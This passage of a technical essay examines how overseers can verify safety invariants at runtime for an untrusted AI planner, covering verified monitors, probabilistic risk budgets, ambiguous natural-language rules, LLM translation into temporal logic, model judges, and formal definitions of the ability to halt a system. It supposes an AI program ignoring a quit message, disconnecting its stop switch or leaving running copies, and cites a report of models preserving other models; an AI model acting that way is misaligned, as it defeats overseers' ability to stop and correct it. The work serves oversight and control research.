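Measurements of physical systems are never exact, but the systems' equations of motion limit what can happen between two readings. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, use these limits to check whether a safety proof still applies at runtime. They start with a model of a controller and its physical surroundings, and a proof, based on an inductive invariant J, that every run of the model is safe. From the model they derive a runtime monitor that tests whether the model allows the change between two successive readings. If it does, the safety proof still applies; otherwise, the real system has departed from the model, and a fallback controller takes over. Because they derive the monitor by proof, its correctness doesn't have to be assumed.

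Monitoring the safety condition directly would be simpler, but the warning would often come too late. A car that raises an alarm when it comes within a foot of another car may already be unable to stop. The invariant therefore has to account for stopping distance, which depends on speed.

To handle sensor error, Mitsch and Platzer assume that every reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. The controller may act only if J will hold for *every* true value within Δ of the next reading, given that it holds for every true value within Δ of the current one. This is a knowledge predicate, since it requires J throughout the observation class. The monitor checks only whether *some* true values, within Δ of the two readings, fit the model. This weaker check is enough because the monitor only tests whether the model could still be correct, and the safety margin is in the controller. Mitsch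 and Platzer prove that each step preserves J when both checks are in place.

A monitor that compares each reading only with the one before it can miss a gradual change. Suppose an aircraft is avoiding another that is assumed to fly at constant speed, and each measurement of that speed is off by at most 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so the monitor must accept differences of that size. If the readings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each is within 0.2 of the one before, and the monitor raises no alarm. But the first reading puts the true speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the fourth puts it between 0.7 and 0.9, so the speed can't have been constant.

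The improved monitor keeps a lower and an upper bound, tightens them with each reading, and detects the drift when no value fits between them, all without storing the whole history. The pairwise monitor discards everything before the previous reading, so its observation class is larger than the evidence justifies.

The fallback can replace a control decision that the monitor rejects before it takes effect, and the proof covers the result. But if the physical world deviates from the model, for example because the other aircraft speeds up, the monitor detects this only afterwards. The theorem then shows only that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had acted when the deviation began.

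A stuck sensor breaks the assumption about Δ, and the method relies on a separate check, such as comparing several sensors, to detect the fault. The method also needs a good model of the surroundings. Physics provides one for aircraft, but no equation describes how the hospital's storage contractor will behave.

### An untrusted planner on the Moon

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies a case much closer to the hospital's. A language model plans repairs and deliveries for a rover at a simulated lunar base, and a separate program, the executor, decides which planned actions may run. The design treats the planner as completely untrusted.

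The overseer keeps a record in which every relevant fact is true, false or undecided. The record starts from surveyed information, such as where the equipment stands, and after that only measurements can change it. The planner's assertions don't count, nor does the base's inventory list, which may be wrong. After each action, sensors check whether the intended effect occurred. If the result is inconclusive, the fact becomes undecided, even if it was settled before.

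A reversible action may run unless one of its preconditions is known to be false, but an irreversible action may run only if all its preconditions are known to be true. If some are undecided, the executor looks for the set of measurements that would settle them in time and use the fewest resources.

In one mission, a power unit has failed and the only working spare parts are inside units that are switched on. Removing a part from a live unit ruins its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. The executor treats the permission as an undecided fact that only a radio request can settle. An answer takes about 309 seconds and Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, so the rover must ask within the first 616 seconds. In one run, the planner proposed the request at 723 seconds, and the executor stopped the mission with the part still in place.

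Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action ever runs on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The surveyed information is correct at the start.
- Actions change only what their descriptions list.
- Nothing relevant changes between the last reading of the equipment and the action that follows it.
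- Conclusive measurements are correct.

The simulations fit the theorem. In 21,000 trials with correct measurements, the executor allowed no hazardous actions, meaning irreversible actions with a false precondition. An alternative rule, which lets any action run unless a precondition is known to be false, allowed a hazardous action in about 7 percent of trials. In 58 more detailed runs with the language model, the executor withheld all 23 irreversible actions that had an undecided precondition. The planner had proposed 19 of these unprompted, and the experimenters had inserted the other four.

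The last assumption does not always hold in practice, so the researchers measured how often it failed. Of 5,537 sensor values in the detailed runs, 40 (0.7 percent) disagreed with the simulator. When the researchers injected errors into the trials, no hazardous actions occurred at error rates up to 2 percent. There were two in 1,000 trials at 5 percent and four at 10 percent. These results are only partly reassuring because the injected errors were independent of one another. On the Moon, low-angle sunlight could cause errors in several camera readings at once, and the paper lists low-angle shadows and correlated obstructions as future work.

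A record of separate facts also holds less information than an observation class. If one of two disks has failed and nobody knows which, the record lists each as "undecided" and omits the fact that exactly one still works, unless that fact has its own entry. Losing this information can block a permissible step but can't allow a forbidden one.

### A stop relay

Overseers can never know some facts in the strict sense, because the available tests are imperfect. Suppose their stop button works through a relay, an electrically operated switch. From experience with similar relays, they think this one works with probability 0.98. A working relay always passes their test, but a broken one passes 10 percent of the time.

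A failed test proves that the relay is broken. A pass proves nothing, because the observation class still contains a state in which the relay is broken and passed anyway. The verdict stays "unknown" however often they repeat the test. But a pass is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

P(works | pass) = 0.98 × 1 / (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1) = 0.98 / 0.982 ≈ 0.998

Suppose a working relay breaks with probability 1 percent in each hour and stays broken. After t hours without another test, the probability that it works is 0.998 × 0.99ᵗ, which is 0.959 after four hours and 0.949 after five. If the plan may continue only while this probability is at least 0.95, it must stop between the fourth and fifth hours, even though no one has acted and no reading has changed. So the plan must include retests. A pass after four hours raises the probability to 0.996, and passing a retest every four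 hours keeps it above 0.95.

This assumes that each test of a broken relay has an independent one-in-ten chance of giving a wrong result. Instead, 10 percent of faults may be of a type that the test can't detect, such as a contact that carries the small test current but not the full load. A relay with that type of fault passes every time, and the probability that a relay has one grows as it ages. With the same figures, the probability that a relay works falls below 0.95 after 41 hours even if it has just passed another test, so the overseers would need a different test.

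*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the general form of such monitoring. Each state is assigned a risk, such as the probability of a crash within a certain number of steps. The monitor weights each state's risk by the probability of that state given the readings so far, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. In the paper's example, an aircraft coming in to land uses an imprecise camera system to track a maintenance vehicle near the runway, and must decide whether to abort the landing.

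Some uncertainties, such as what the vehicle's driver will choose to do, have no sensible probability, so the monitor assumes the worst case. Overseers who know only that the relay's failure rate is between 1 and 3 percent an hour could do the same and assume 3 percent. At that rate, the probability that the relay is still working falls below their 0.95 threshold before the end of the second hour.

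If the threshold is zero, this monitor raises an alarm unless every state compatible with the readings is free of risk. Computing the risk is harder when a model contains both probabilities and free choices. Tracking every possible distribution over states can take exponential memory, but Junges and colleagues found another method that runs in polynomial time. All of this requires a model with roughly the right probabilities.

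### Strict knowledge or a threshold

A strict rule can stop a plan altogether. If every step required the overseers to *know* that the relay works, no step could run, because their test can't establish that. Huang and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem when they tried a rule that requires knowledge before every action, even reversible ones. Their rover can read the label on a stand only with an empty gripper, and can identify what it is holding only by putting it down on a stand known to be free. In some runs it had done neither, and the rule kept it from putting the object down until it knew more, which it could do only by putting the object down. Of the 21,000 trials with correct measurements, 328 ran out of planning attempts, nearly all because of the gripper. Their own rule, which is strict only about irreversible actions, never caused this deadlock and was just as safe.

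A threshold avoids the deadlock, but whether the overseers meet it depends on their prior. If they had started at 0.5 instead of 0.98, a pass would have raised their confidence only to 0.91. A single pass is enough to reach 0.95 only if the prior is at least about 0.66. Experience with similar relays may justify a prior of 0.98, but only for ordinary service.

Meeting a confidence threshold at every step also doesn't ensure the same confidence in the whole plan. Someone who knows each of several facts knows them all, which is why the step check works with knowledge predicates. But if 40 steps each rely on a different, independent fact that is 95 percent likely, the chance that all 40 facts are true is about 13 percent. The relay shows the same effect over time. With a retest every four hours, the overseers' confidence that it works never drops below 0.95. Yet over a 40-hour plan, a relay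 that worked at the start has a 33 percent chance of breaking at some point, and the plan then runs without a working stop button until a retest reveals the fault.

The overseers can handle this by limiting the total risk. Let b be the risk the plan has taken so far, and let r be the probability, given the readings, that the next step's precondition is false. The guard allows the step only if b + r ≤ 0.05, and then sets b′ = b + r. The predicate b ≤ 0.05 is inductive for the same reason that n ≥ 1 was. The probability that any step ran on a false precondition is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the errors are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances.

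But each step must then meet a much stricter standard. If 40 steps share the risk budget equally, each is allowed a risk of 0.125 percent, so a fact that is 99.8 percent likely, like the one about the freshly tested relay, is too doubtful. The calculation also depends on accurate values of r.

Strict knowledge still involves some guessing at probabilities. The table of copies rests on the assumption that at most one can fail in any hour, which leaves out a fire that destroys both because someone decided that a fire was too unlikely to include. A strict rule applies that kind of judgement once, when people draw up the model, whereas a threshold applies it openly at every step.

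The hospital could sensibly use the strict rule where an error would be permanent and a good measurement is available, and a risk budget for everything else. Step 29 would wait for restore tests run immediately beforehand. No test can guarantee that the stop relay will work, so its risk would count against the budget. The hospital could reduce that risk by testing more often or by fitting a second relay of a different make.

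## Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture: invariants written in ordinary language

Every guard so far tests a condition that is definitely true or false in each state, even if nobody can find out which. People who run hospitals rarely write such conditions, and instead write sentences like "no confidential data has been sent to outsiders". A log of everything the hospital has sent can serve as a history variable, but someone still has to decide what counts as confidential data and who counts as an outsider.

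### Three defects in one sentence

A sentence is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct readings. "Outsiders" could mean people the hospital doesn't employ, or people who haven't signed its confidentiality agreement. The staff of the new data centre have signed but are not employees, so they are outsiders on one reading and not on the other. ("Can still halt" has several readings too.)

A word is *vague* if it has borderline cases even after everyone has agreed on a reading. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, but our use of the word doesn't fix an exact number of hairs as the cutoff. "Confidential" is vague in the same way. A named patient's diagnosis is confidential, and the number of patients the hospital treated last year is not. The number of people in one small village who have a rare disease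 is a borderline case.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor any fact about the world settles whether the word applies. Waismann's example is gold. Its spectrum seems to define it precisely, but a substance might turn up that passes every chemical test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. He thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are. H. L. A. Hart later applied the idea to legal rules.

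Suppose one step of the plan sends an outside firm a language model that the hospital trained on its patient records. No record leaves the building, but someone with the model may be able to extract parts of the records from it. The managers were thinking of files and emails when they wrote their sentence, and the ordinary use of "data" and "sent" doesn't settle whether sending the model counts as sending data.

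Doubt about whether a word in an invariant applies differs from a monitor's "unknown" verdict, because the overseers could know everything about the trained model and still not know whether the invariant is true. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. Overseers need to separate them because a better sensor can resolve doubt about the facts, but someone has to decide what the word covers.

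### Two checkers with two readings

Let A be "nobody off the payroll has received confidential data" and B be "nobody without a signed agreement has received confidential data". Step 12 copies the records to the data centre. The overseer checking it has B in mind and passes it because the data centre's staff have signed. Step 20 emails some records to a newly hired researcher who hasn't yet signed an agreement. A different overseer checks this step with A in mind and passes it because the researcher is on the payroll.

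Each overseer applied their own reading correctly, but step 12 broke A and step 20 broke B, so A and B are now both false. The induction needs one predicate that every step preserves, and nobody checked whether step 12 preserves A or step 20 preserves B.

The overseers could require A ∧ B throughout. That is safe whichever reading the managers intended, but it forbids the move to the data centre. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) calls a formula *sufficient* if it implies the intended condition, which makes it safe to enforce, and *necessary* if the intended condition implies it, which makes it safe to rely on. On either reading of the hospital's sentence, A ∧ B is sufficient and A ∨ B is necessary. The paper calls the gap between them the ambiguity residue, which here consists of the states in which exactly one of A and B is true. These states show the overseers what to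 ask the managers: whether a contractor who has signed counts as an outsider, and whether an employee who hasn't signed does.

Acar and Goldweber tested the idea on security rules at Amazon Web Services (AWS). A language model writes several candidate formulas for a rule, a solver sorts them by logical strength, and a model then answers narrow questions about the difference between neighbouring candidates. One rule requires logging for all "methods" of a web service. Four of the ten candidates meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", which is trivially true of a service with no methods. Three others also required at least one method to exist. AWS treats a service without logging as a violation, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong formula.

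The candidates disagreed for 20 of 64 rules. For those 20, the researchers deployed compliant and violating configurations to see what AWS allows, and an expert then judged the choices. Acar and Goldweber's method chose a safe formula every time, while a majority vote chose an unsafe one in five cases. The guarantee depends on the model answering the narrow questions correctly. In a larger test with 152 statements, an audit found three unsafe choices, and there may be more because the researchers inspected only the cases a model had flagged.

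### A chain of small steps

Suppose the plan sends an outside contractor statistics for testing the new software. Let k be the number of patients in the smallest group that a table describes. A table with k = 10,000 reveals nothing about anyone, but one with k = 1 reveals a patient's diagnosis. Suppose k starts at 10,000, and each of 40 steps adds a detail, such as an age band or a postcode, that shrinks the smallest group by a fifth. Since 10,000 × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 1.3, the smallest group in the last table has about one patient.

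An overseer who compares each table with the one before might reason as follows:

1. The table with k = 10,000 is not confidential.
2. If a table is not confidential, a table whose smallest group is a fifth smaller isn't either.
3. Therefore the table after 40 steps is not confidential.

This is a *sorites* argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, such an argument needs a series in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first member and false of the last. Premise 2 states that the vague word keeps applying across small differences, a property philosophers call *tolerance*.

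It also has the form of a step check, with premise 1 as initiation and premise 2 as consecution. The induction is valid and the conclusion is false, so premise 2 must fail for at least one of the 40 steps. But the overseer can't tell where it fails by checking the steps one at a time, because no single step seems to make the difference.

The usual remedy is to set a precise threshold. Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. The hospital could require k ≥ 50, and the guard would then block step 24, which takes k from about 59 to about 47. The choice of 50 is arbitrary, but that does no harm if the threshold is high enough that every permitted table is *clearly* not confidential. The guard would then block all the borderline tables, along with some harmless ones.

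The threshold k should also apply to what the contractor can work out from everything received so far, not just from the latest table. Suppose Monday's table shows 60 patients with HIV and Tuesday's shows 61. Both tables pass, but anyone who knows who was admitted in between, and that she was the only one, can infer her diagnosis.

### A formula in an unforeseen case

A formula is true or false even in cases its writers never considered. Suppose the hospital's programmers replace the managers' sentence with "no file containing a patient record has gone to an address off the approved list". A trained model is not a patient record, so this condition stays true when the plan sends the model outside the hospital. The step passes the check, and the proof that the plan satisfies the formula is correct.

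Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when something speakers took for granted stops being true. "Mother", Jackson's example of a word that needs a careful designation, caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who gave birth. The hospital took for granted that patient data leaves only in files and messages. It can record this as a domain assumption and have the guard block any type of step that isn't on a list of known types. That helps, but the list has open texture too, because "install software" might turn out to cover sending the trained model. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises Waismann as claiming that no set of rules can settle how an open-textured term applies in all possible situations.

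### Translating requirements into temporal logic

Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its operators include G ("always") and F ("eventually"), which appeared in the definition of diagnosability, as well as X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). An invariant has the form G p. Few hospital managers can write LTL, so the obvious plan is to have a language model translate their requirements into it.

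Researchers have tested several ways of using language models to translate written requirements into formal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six general-purpose models. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) used small open models that an organisation can run on its own machines, and gave them similar sentences with their translations. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had a model break each sentence into a tree of conditions, which fixed rules then turned into a formula. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built a system that questions whoever wrote the requirement before translating it into a related logic with time limits and numerical values.

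| Study | Requirements | What counted as correct, and who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 from seven software documents; five attempts by each model | Same meaning as the sentence; manual review of all 450 formulas | 63 to 83 percent of attempts, depending on the model |
| Andresel and colleagues | 36 hard cases, with no near-copies among the stored examples | Agreement with one expert's reading; alternatively, any reading the researchers found plausible | 50.0 percent; 63.9 percent |
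| Ma and colleagues | 112 from two spacecraft systems | Equivalence to an agreed reference formula; two experts, who both had to accept it | 88.4 percent, against 43.8 for GPT-4o alone |
| Fang and colleagues | Two benchmarks | Symbols that match a reference formula, position by position; alternatively, same verdict on test signals; both computed automatically | 67.1 and 70.7 percent; 82.7 and 84.9 percent |

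The percentages aren't comparable, since each study counted something different. Ma and colleagues also left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL can't express them.

The worst results in the six-model test came from requirements that resemble safety invariants. One allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17 percent of attempts got it right. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This sounds right but forbids nothing, because when one of the conditions does hold, the "if" part is false and the whole formula is true whatever happens to the override. Another requirement let the person who started a call talk and everyone else only listen. Many formulas covered just one half, and 27 percent of attempts succeeded. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language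 Assertions* (2026) also warns that models sometimes omit part of a sentence, and proposes sampling many translations and filtering out those that don't match the original.

All of these models are older than the best available, and slips of logic should become rarer as models improve. But even a better model can't determine which reading the managers meant if they never said. Five of the 36 hard cases account for the gap between Andresel and colleagues' two scores, and in those five the system chose a plausible reading that wasn't the expert's. One sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which may mean that a and b are both false or only that they aren't both true. The system chose the expert's reading when its stored examples included a near-copy of the sentence, and the other reading when the researchers removed the near-copy. When they changed the formula stored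 with the near-copy, the translation changed too, so the stored example had determined the reading without anyone asking the sentence's author.

The remaining errors made by Ma and colleagues' system were also of this kind. In one example, a spacecraft had to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible", which the system translated as "eventually" and the experts as "at the next step". The experts may well have been right, but they relied on professional knowledge that wasn't in the sentence.

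The natural way to clarify an unclear requirement is to ask its author. Fang and colleagues' system does this for "vague" requirements, a term they use more broadly than philosophers do, for any requirement with missing or imprecise details. In their example, a requirement says that if one signal exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, a second signal "will decrease" for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much, and the requirement's author answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the author answers that they begin when the first signal first exceeds 0.2. In the study, ten people with at least three years' experience of the logic used in the formulas answered such questions. They judged between 92 and 98 percent of the resulting formulas correct, depending on the benchmark and the type of defect.

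Yet the example's final formula is wrong. Under the paper's own definitions, it requires the second signal to be *below* 0.5, not to fall *by* 0.5, during the first 30 seconds of the run, even if the first signal doesn't exceed 0.2 until much later. Whoever writes a requirement should therefore test the finished formula on a few concrete cases to check that it gives the expected results. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines for a similar purpose.

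Someone also has to notice that a sentence is ambiguous before they can ask what it means. In Fang and colleagues' test with planted ambiguities, general-purpose models correctly distinguished ambiguous sentences from clear ones in only 43 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for computer science students and 93 percent for a model trained for the task.

Even a perfect translation of an invariant into temporal logic may achieve little. The formula G ¬p, where p stands for "confidential data has been sent to outsiders", faithfully translates the hospital's sentence, but p is still ambiguous, vague and open-textured.

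### Leaving the judgement to a person or a model

The overseers could accept this and leave the sentence in words. Before each step, a person or a language model would read a description of what the step does and decide whether the sentence would still be true afterwards.

The best argument for relying on a judge is that a judge can respond to cases nobody foresaw. A sensible judge who reads that the plan is about to send away a model trained on patient records will stop and ask, even though no rule mentions trained models. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can then decide the case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

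The consistency of such judges depends heavily on the rules they apply. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether each of 5,000 responses complied with the document in which OpenAI sets out how its own models should behave. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most disputes were about interpretation. For example, when a user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omission itself as inaccurate.

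Narrower rubrics produce much better agreement. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research integrity norms, two model judges agreed on 96.3 percent of about 20,500 responses, and three people all agreed on 88.3 percent of about 1,000. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judge agreed 86.7 percent of the time on whether a response was an instance of a named violation.

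Matters of degree are harder to judge consistently. The two model judges in *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) agreed on whether the model had complied with a request for 94.9 percent of responses, but gave the same harm score to only 63 percent, though their scores were almost never more than one point apart. *SpecEval* (2025) found that some models are systematically stricter judges than others, so replacing the judge halfway through a plan could change what counts as a violation.

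Joseph Halpern's *Intransitivity and Vagueness* describes such disagreement by treating the condition as true or false in every state, while allowing people to report differently on the same state. A judge's verdict is then another proxy predicate, "this judge reports that nothing confidential has gone out", and it needs a domain assumption like any other. Agreement is only weak evidence for that assumption. In Acar and Goldweber's study, five samples from the same model gave unanimous answers to 86 percent of the narrow questions, but all five could repeat the same mistake, so they also checked 30 of the answers that the method had relied on. A solver confirmed 22, refuted one and could not decide seven.

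The main objection to judges is that their verdicts on individual steps don't combine into a guarantee about the plan. As with confidence thresholds, small failure rates accumulate. If two judges agree on 96.3 percent of steps and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all 40 steps only 22 percent of the time. That figure may be too low, because most steps of a migration are easier to judge than the responses in a benchmark. But a verdict covers only the case the judge considered, while a step check covers every state in which the predicate is true. Approving the plan in advance would therefore require a judge to review 2⁴⁰ runs, which isn't feasible.

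Verdicts on separate cases may also contradict each other. Acar and Goldweber asked their model whether each candidate formula, considered by itself, was strong enough to guarantee the whole sentence. For 3 of the 20 rules, it accepted a weaker formula and rejected a stronger one that implies it. This method led to an unsafe choice for five rules and no choice for six. The model had made no unsafe choices when each question was only about the difference between two neighbouring formulas.

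The hospital can keep a sharp formula φ as the guard and give the judge a veto. This provides much of the benefit of a judge without relying on the judge's consistency. If every step the guard permits preserves φ, so does every step that remains after the vetoes. An inconsistent judge may waste time or block something urgent, but it can't make φ false.

A veto may lead the managers to change the formula, for instance by adding that no model trained on patient records has left the hospital. The overseers must then restart the induction by establishing that the new formula is true now and checking the remaining steps against it, because the earlier approvals applied to the old formula. If step 12 sent a trained model along with the records, the new formula is already false, and no later step can make it true.

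## Ability: "overseers can still halt the system"

"The overseers can still halt the system" contains a noun phrase and a verb that are both unclear. "Halt" might mean stopping one program or stopping everything that program has set in motion. "Can" is the better place to start, because logicians have defined it exactly, and systems that nobody could stop still satisfy the weaker definitions.

### From a connected switch to a forced halt

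Suppose the planner carries out the hospital's migration itself, as a program on one of the hospital's servers, and the overseers have a switch that sends it a message to quit. The simplest invariant is "the switch is connected". This is a fact about the present state, and a technician can check it by following the cable. But it is only a proxy for the overseers' ability to halt the system, because the program may ignore the message.

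We can instead describe the halt itself in computation tree logic (CTL), which treats the future as a tree with a branch for each way things could go. EF halt means that the system halts on at least one branch from the current state, and AG means that a condition holds in every reachable state. So AG EF halt means that from every reachable state, at least one branch leads to a halt.

This excludes plans with a point of no return, but any possible path to a halt satisfies it, whether or not the overseers cause the halt. EF halt is true in the hospital because the program *might* obey the message. Even without a switch, it would be true if a power cut were possible.

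Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) was designed for claims about who can bring something about. As Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, explain, it replaces CTL's "on some path" and "on every path" with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means that team A has a collective strategy to enforce what follows. For a single step, Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, gives the standard definition: a team can ensure a result if it has a joint action that produces the result however everyone else acts. We can build a version with a time limit from this:

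- H₀: the system has halted.
- Hⱼ₊₁: the system has halted, or the overseers have an action that makes Hⱼ true at the next step, whatever the AI and the environment do.

H_k then means that the overseers can force a halt within k steps. Although H_k is about possibilities, it can serve as a predicate because a model of what everyone could do in a given state makes it true or false of that state. If the program can ignore the message and nothing else stops it, H_k is false for every k until the program has halted. If the switch cuts the server's power and the program can't interfere with the switch, H₁ is true.

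H_k has to hold in every reachable state, because overseers can lose an ability by not using it. Suppose step 17 disconnects the switch. Just before that step, H₁ is true, since an overseer who presses the switch in time will halt the program. If nobody presses it, the step goes ahead and overseers can no longer halt the program. The step check therefore blocks step 17.

The phrase "whatever the AI does" covers only the AI actions listed in the model. That list should include everything the program's accounts and permissions allow, not just the 40 approved steps, because people mostly want to stop a system that has departed from its plan.

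Showing that an AI has no sure way to prevent a halt is weaker than showing that its overseers have a sure way to cause one. Suppose the program needs a network link to act, and at one critical moment it picks one of two links while the overseers block one. The overseers can't guarantee a halt, because the program may have picked the link they left open. The program can't guarantee that it keeps running either, because they may block the link it picked. Wang stresses that one side's inability to ensure a result doesn't give the other side the ability to ensure the opposite.

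### Two switches and one attempt

H_k has another weakness. It lets the overseers' action depend on the actual state, which they may not know.

Suppose the program uses one of two links for the whole migration. Switch A cuts one link and switch B cuts the other. A contractor chose the link last night and left no record. The program has just started a deletion that will finish in a minute, and the switches are in different buildings, so there is time to press only one.

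| | Press A | Press B |
|---|---|---|
| The program uses link A | halts | keeps running |
| The program uses link B | keeps running | halts |

One of the switches works in each state, so H₁ is true in both. The overseers even *know* that H₁ is true, since it holds throughout their observation class. Yet they have no action that they know will halt the program. The trouble is the order of two phrases:

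- For every state in the observation class, some strategy forces a halt. (True here.)
- Some strategy forces a halt from every state in the observation class. (False here.)

Logicians usually require a strategy to be *uniform*, meaning that it prescribes the same action in situations the person can't tell apart. This is necessary but not sufficient, because "press A" is uniform and works if the program happens to be using link A. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways to judge such a strategy. On the *objective* reading, it has to succeed only from the current state, so the overseers "can" halt the program because a lucky guess would do it. On the *subjective* reading, it has to succeed from every state that members of the team consider possible, so the overseers can't halt the program.

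Overseers need the ability to halt the system in the subjective sense. Let C_k mean that they have a single strategy, based only on their own observations, that forces a halt within k steps from every state in the observation class. In the two-switch case, H₁ is true but C₁ is false.

The hospital could make C₁ true by fitting a light that shows which link is in use, or a master switch that cuts both. It could also give the overseers enough time to reach both buildings before the deletion finishes. Then "press A, then press B" works in either state, so C₂ is true. Tossing a coin would give them a 50 percent chance, which is much better than nothing but, like the stop relay that passed its test, is not a guarantee.

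### How hard the question is to compute

If every state of the model is listed, deciding whether a team has a strategy that depends only on its current readings is in the complexity class Δ₂ᵖ, meaning a computer could do it in polynomial time if it could also get instant answers to NP problems. But engineers usually write short descriptions instead of listing every state, and a description with 40 yes-or-no facts can stand for 2⁴⁰ states. He and colleagues prove that for such descriptions the problem is complete for the class P^NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

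Some of the difficulty comes from not knowing the current state. When the question is only whether a team can ensure something in one step, the objective version needs at most polynomial memory, but the subjective version, which is the one overseers need, is already P^NEXP-complete.

Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, shows that giving players a fixed amount of memory leaves the complexity for listed models at the level of Δ₂ᵖ, but that the problem is undecidable for three or more players if they may use any finite amount. Dima and Ţiplea prove that it is also undecidable when players remember everything. For any Turing machine, they construct a game in which two teammates, who each see only one signal, try to stay out of an error state against a third player. Each teammate must make the same move in histories that look the same to that teammate,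 and the construction uses this to make their moves copy out the machine's tape step by step. The team can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide that for every machine, so none can decide for every such game whether the team can succeed.

This matters less for the hospital because the undecidable problem has no time limit. With a fixed k and a finite model, there are only finitely many strategies to try, though there may be far too many in practice. The problem is also decidable without a time limit when information is hierarchical. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) defines this as a ranking of the players in which each observes at least as much as everyone below. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano,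 2018) extends the result to ATL. A hospital can move towards hierarchical information by giving the senior overseer every reading that the junior ones have.

More importantly, all these results are about whether *any* halting strategy exists. The hospital can instead write down one procedure, such as "the duty officer revokes the program's credentials on a server it can't reach, and then cuts both links". Checking whether any run defeats that fixed procedure is an ordinary verification problem. The condition "this procedure works from here" is stronger than C_k, so it may block a plan that another procedure could have halted, but overseers can't use a procedure in an emergency if nobody has found it.

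### What counts as halted

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count a shutdown as complete only when the AI system and any subagents have shut down. They note that "just pull the plug" works for simple systems but may be dangerous for one that runs an electricity network and ineffective for one that has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, they say, the system would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

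If the planner has started a second copy of itself at the new data centre, cutting the hospital's links leaves that copy running. The state therefore needs a history variable that lists every process the planner or its delegated agents have started and every credential they have issued. Relying on the planner to shut down its delegates would be unwise, since Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models.

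Orders already sent are harder to halt, because carrying them out may no longer depend on any AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) observes that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop must close each of them. Suppose step 26 is an email telling a contractor to shred the old disks on Friday. If the overseers halt the program on Wednesday, the disks still get shredded unless someone cancels the order. If the contractor accepts cancellations until noon on Thursday, the overseers can halt the shredding only until then. An order that nobody can recall should have to pass the same guard as the act it orders.

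Stopping a system can itself do damage. A chemical plant contains heat, pressure and reacting material, and Perez explains that an abrupt halt may cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. The hospital's plan has a milder version of this problem. While the program is redirecting the clinics, some write to the old site and some to the new one. If everything stops at that point, a doctor may see only some of a patient's recent entries.

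For this plan, "halted" could mean that all of the following are true:

- No process that the planner or its delegates started is running.
- No task or order from any of them will still take effect.
- Every clinic can read and write the same complete set of records.

The last condition affects k. If a half-finished redirection takes 20 minutes to undo, the overseers can't halt the plan within five minutes at that point, even if their switch works perfectly. The planner would have to redirect one clinic at a time, with a way to undo the change after each one, or the hospital would have to accept a larger k.

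### Article 14 and *The Law of Stop*

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act is a legal counterpart of this invariant. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording is better than "the switch is connected" because it requires an ability and specifies the intended result.

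But Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the Act doesn't settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, what counts as a safe state, or how to deal with a system that resists. These gaps correspond closely to parts of the formal definition: the team A, the readings its strategy may use, the meaning of "halt", and the clause "whatever the AI does". The quoted provision also sets no time limit corresponding to k. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

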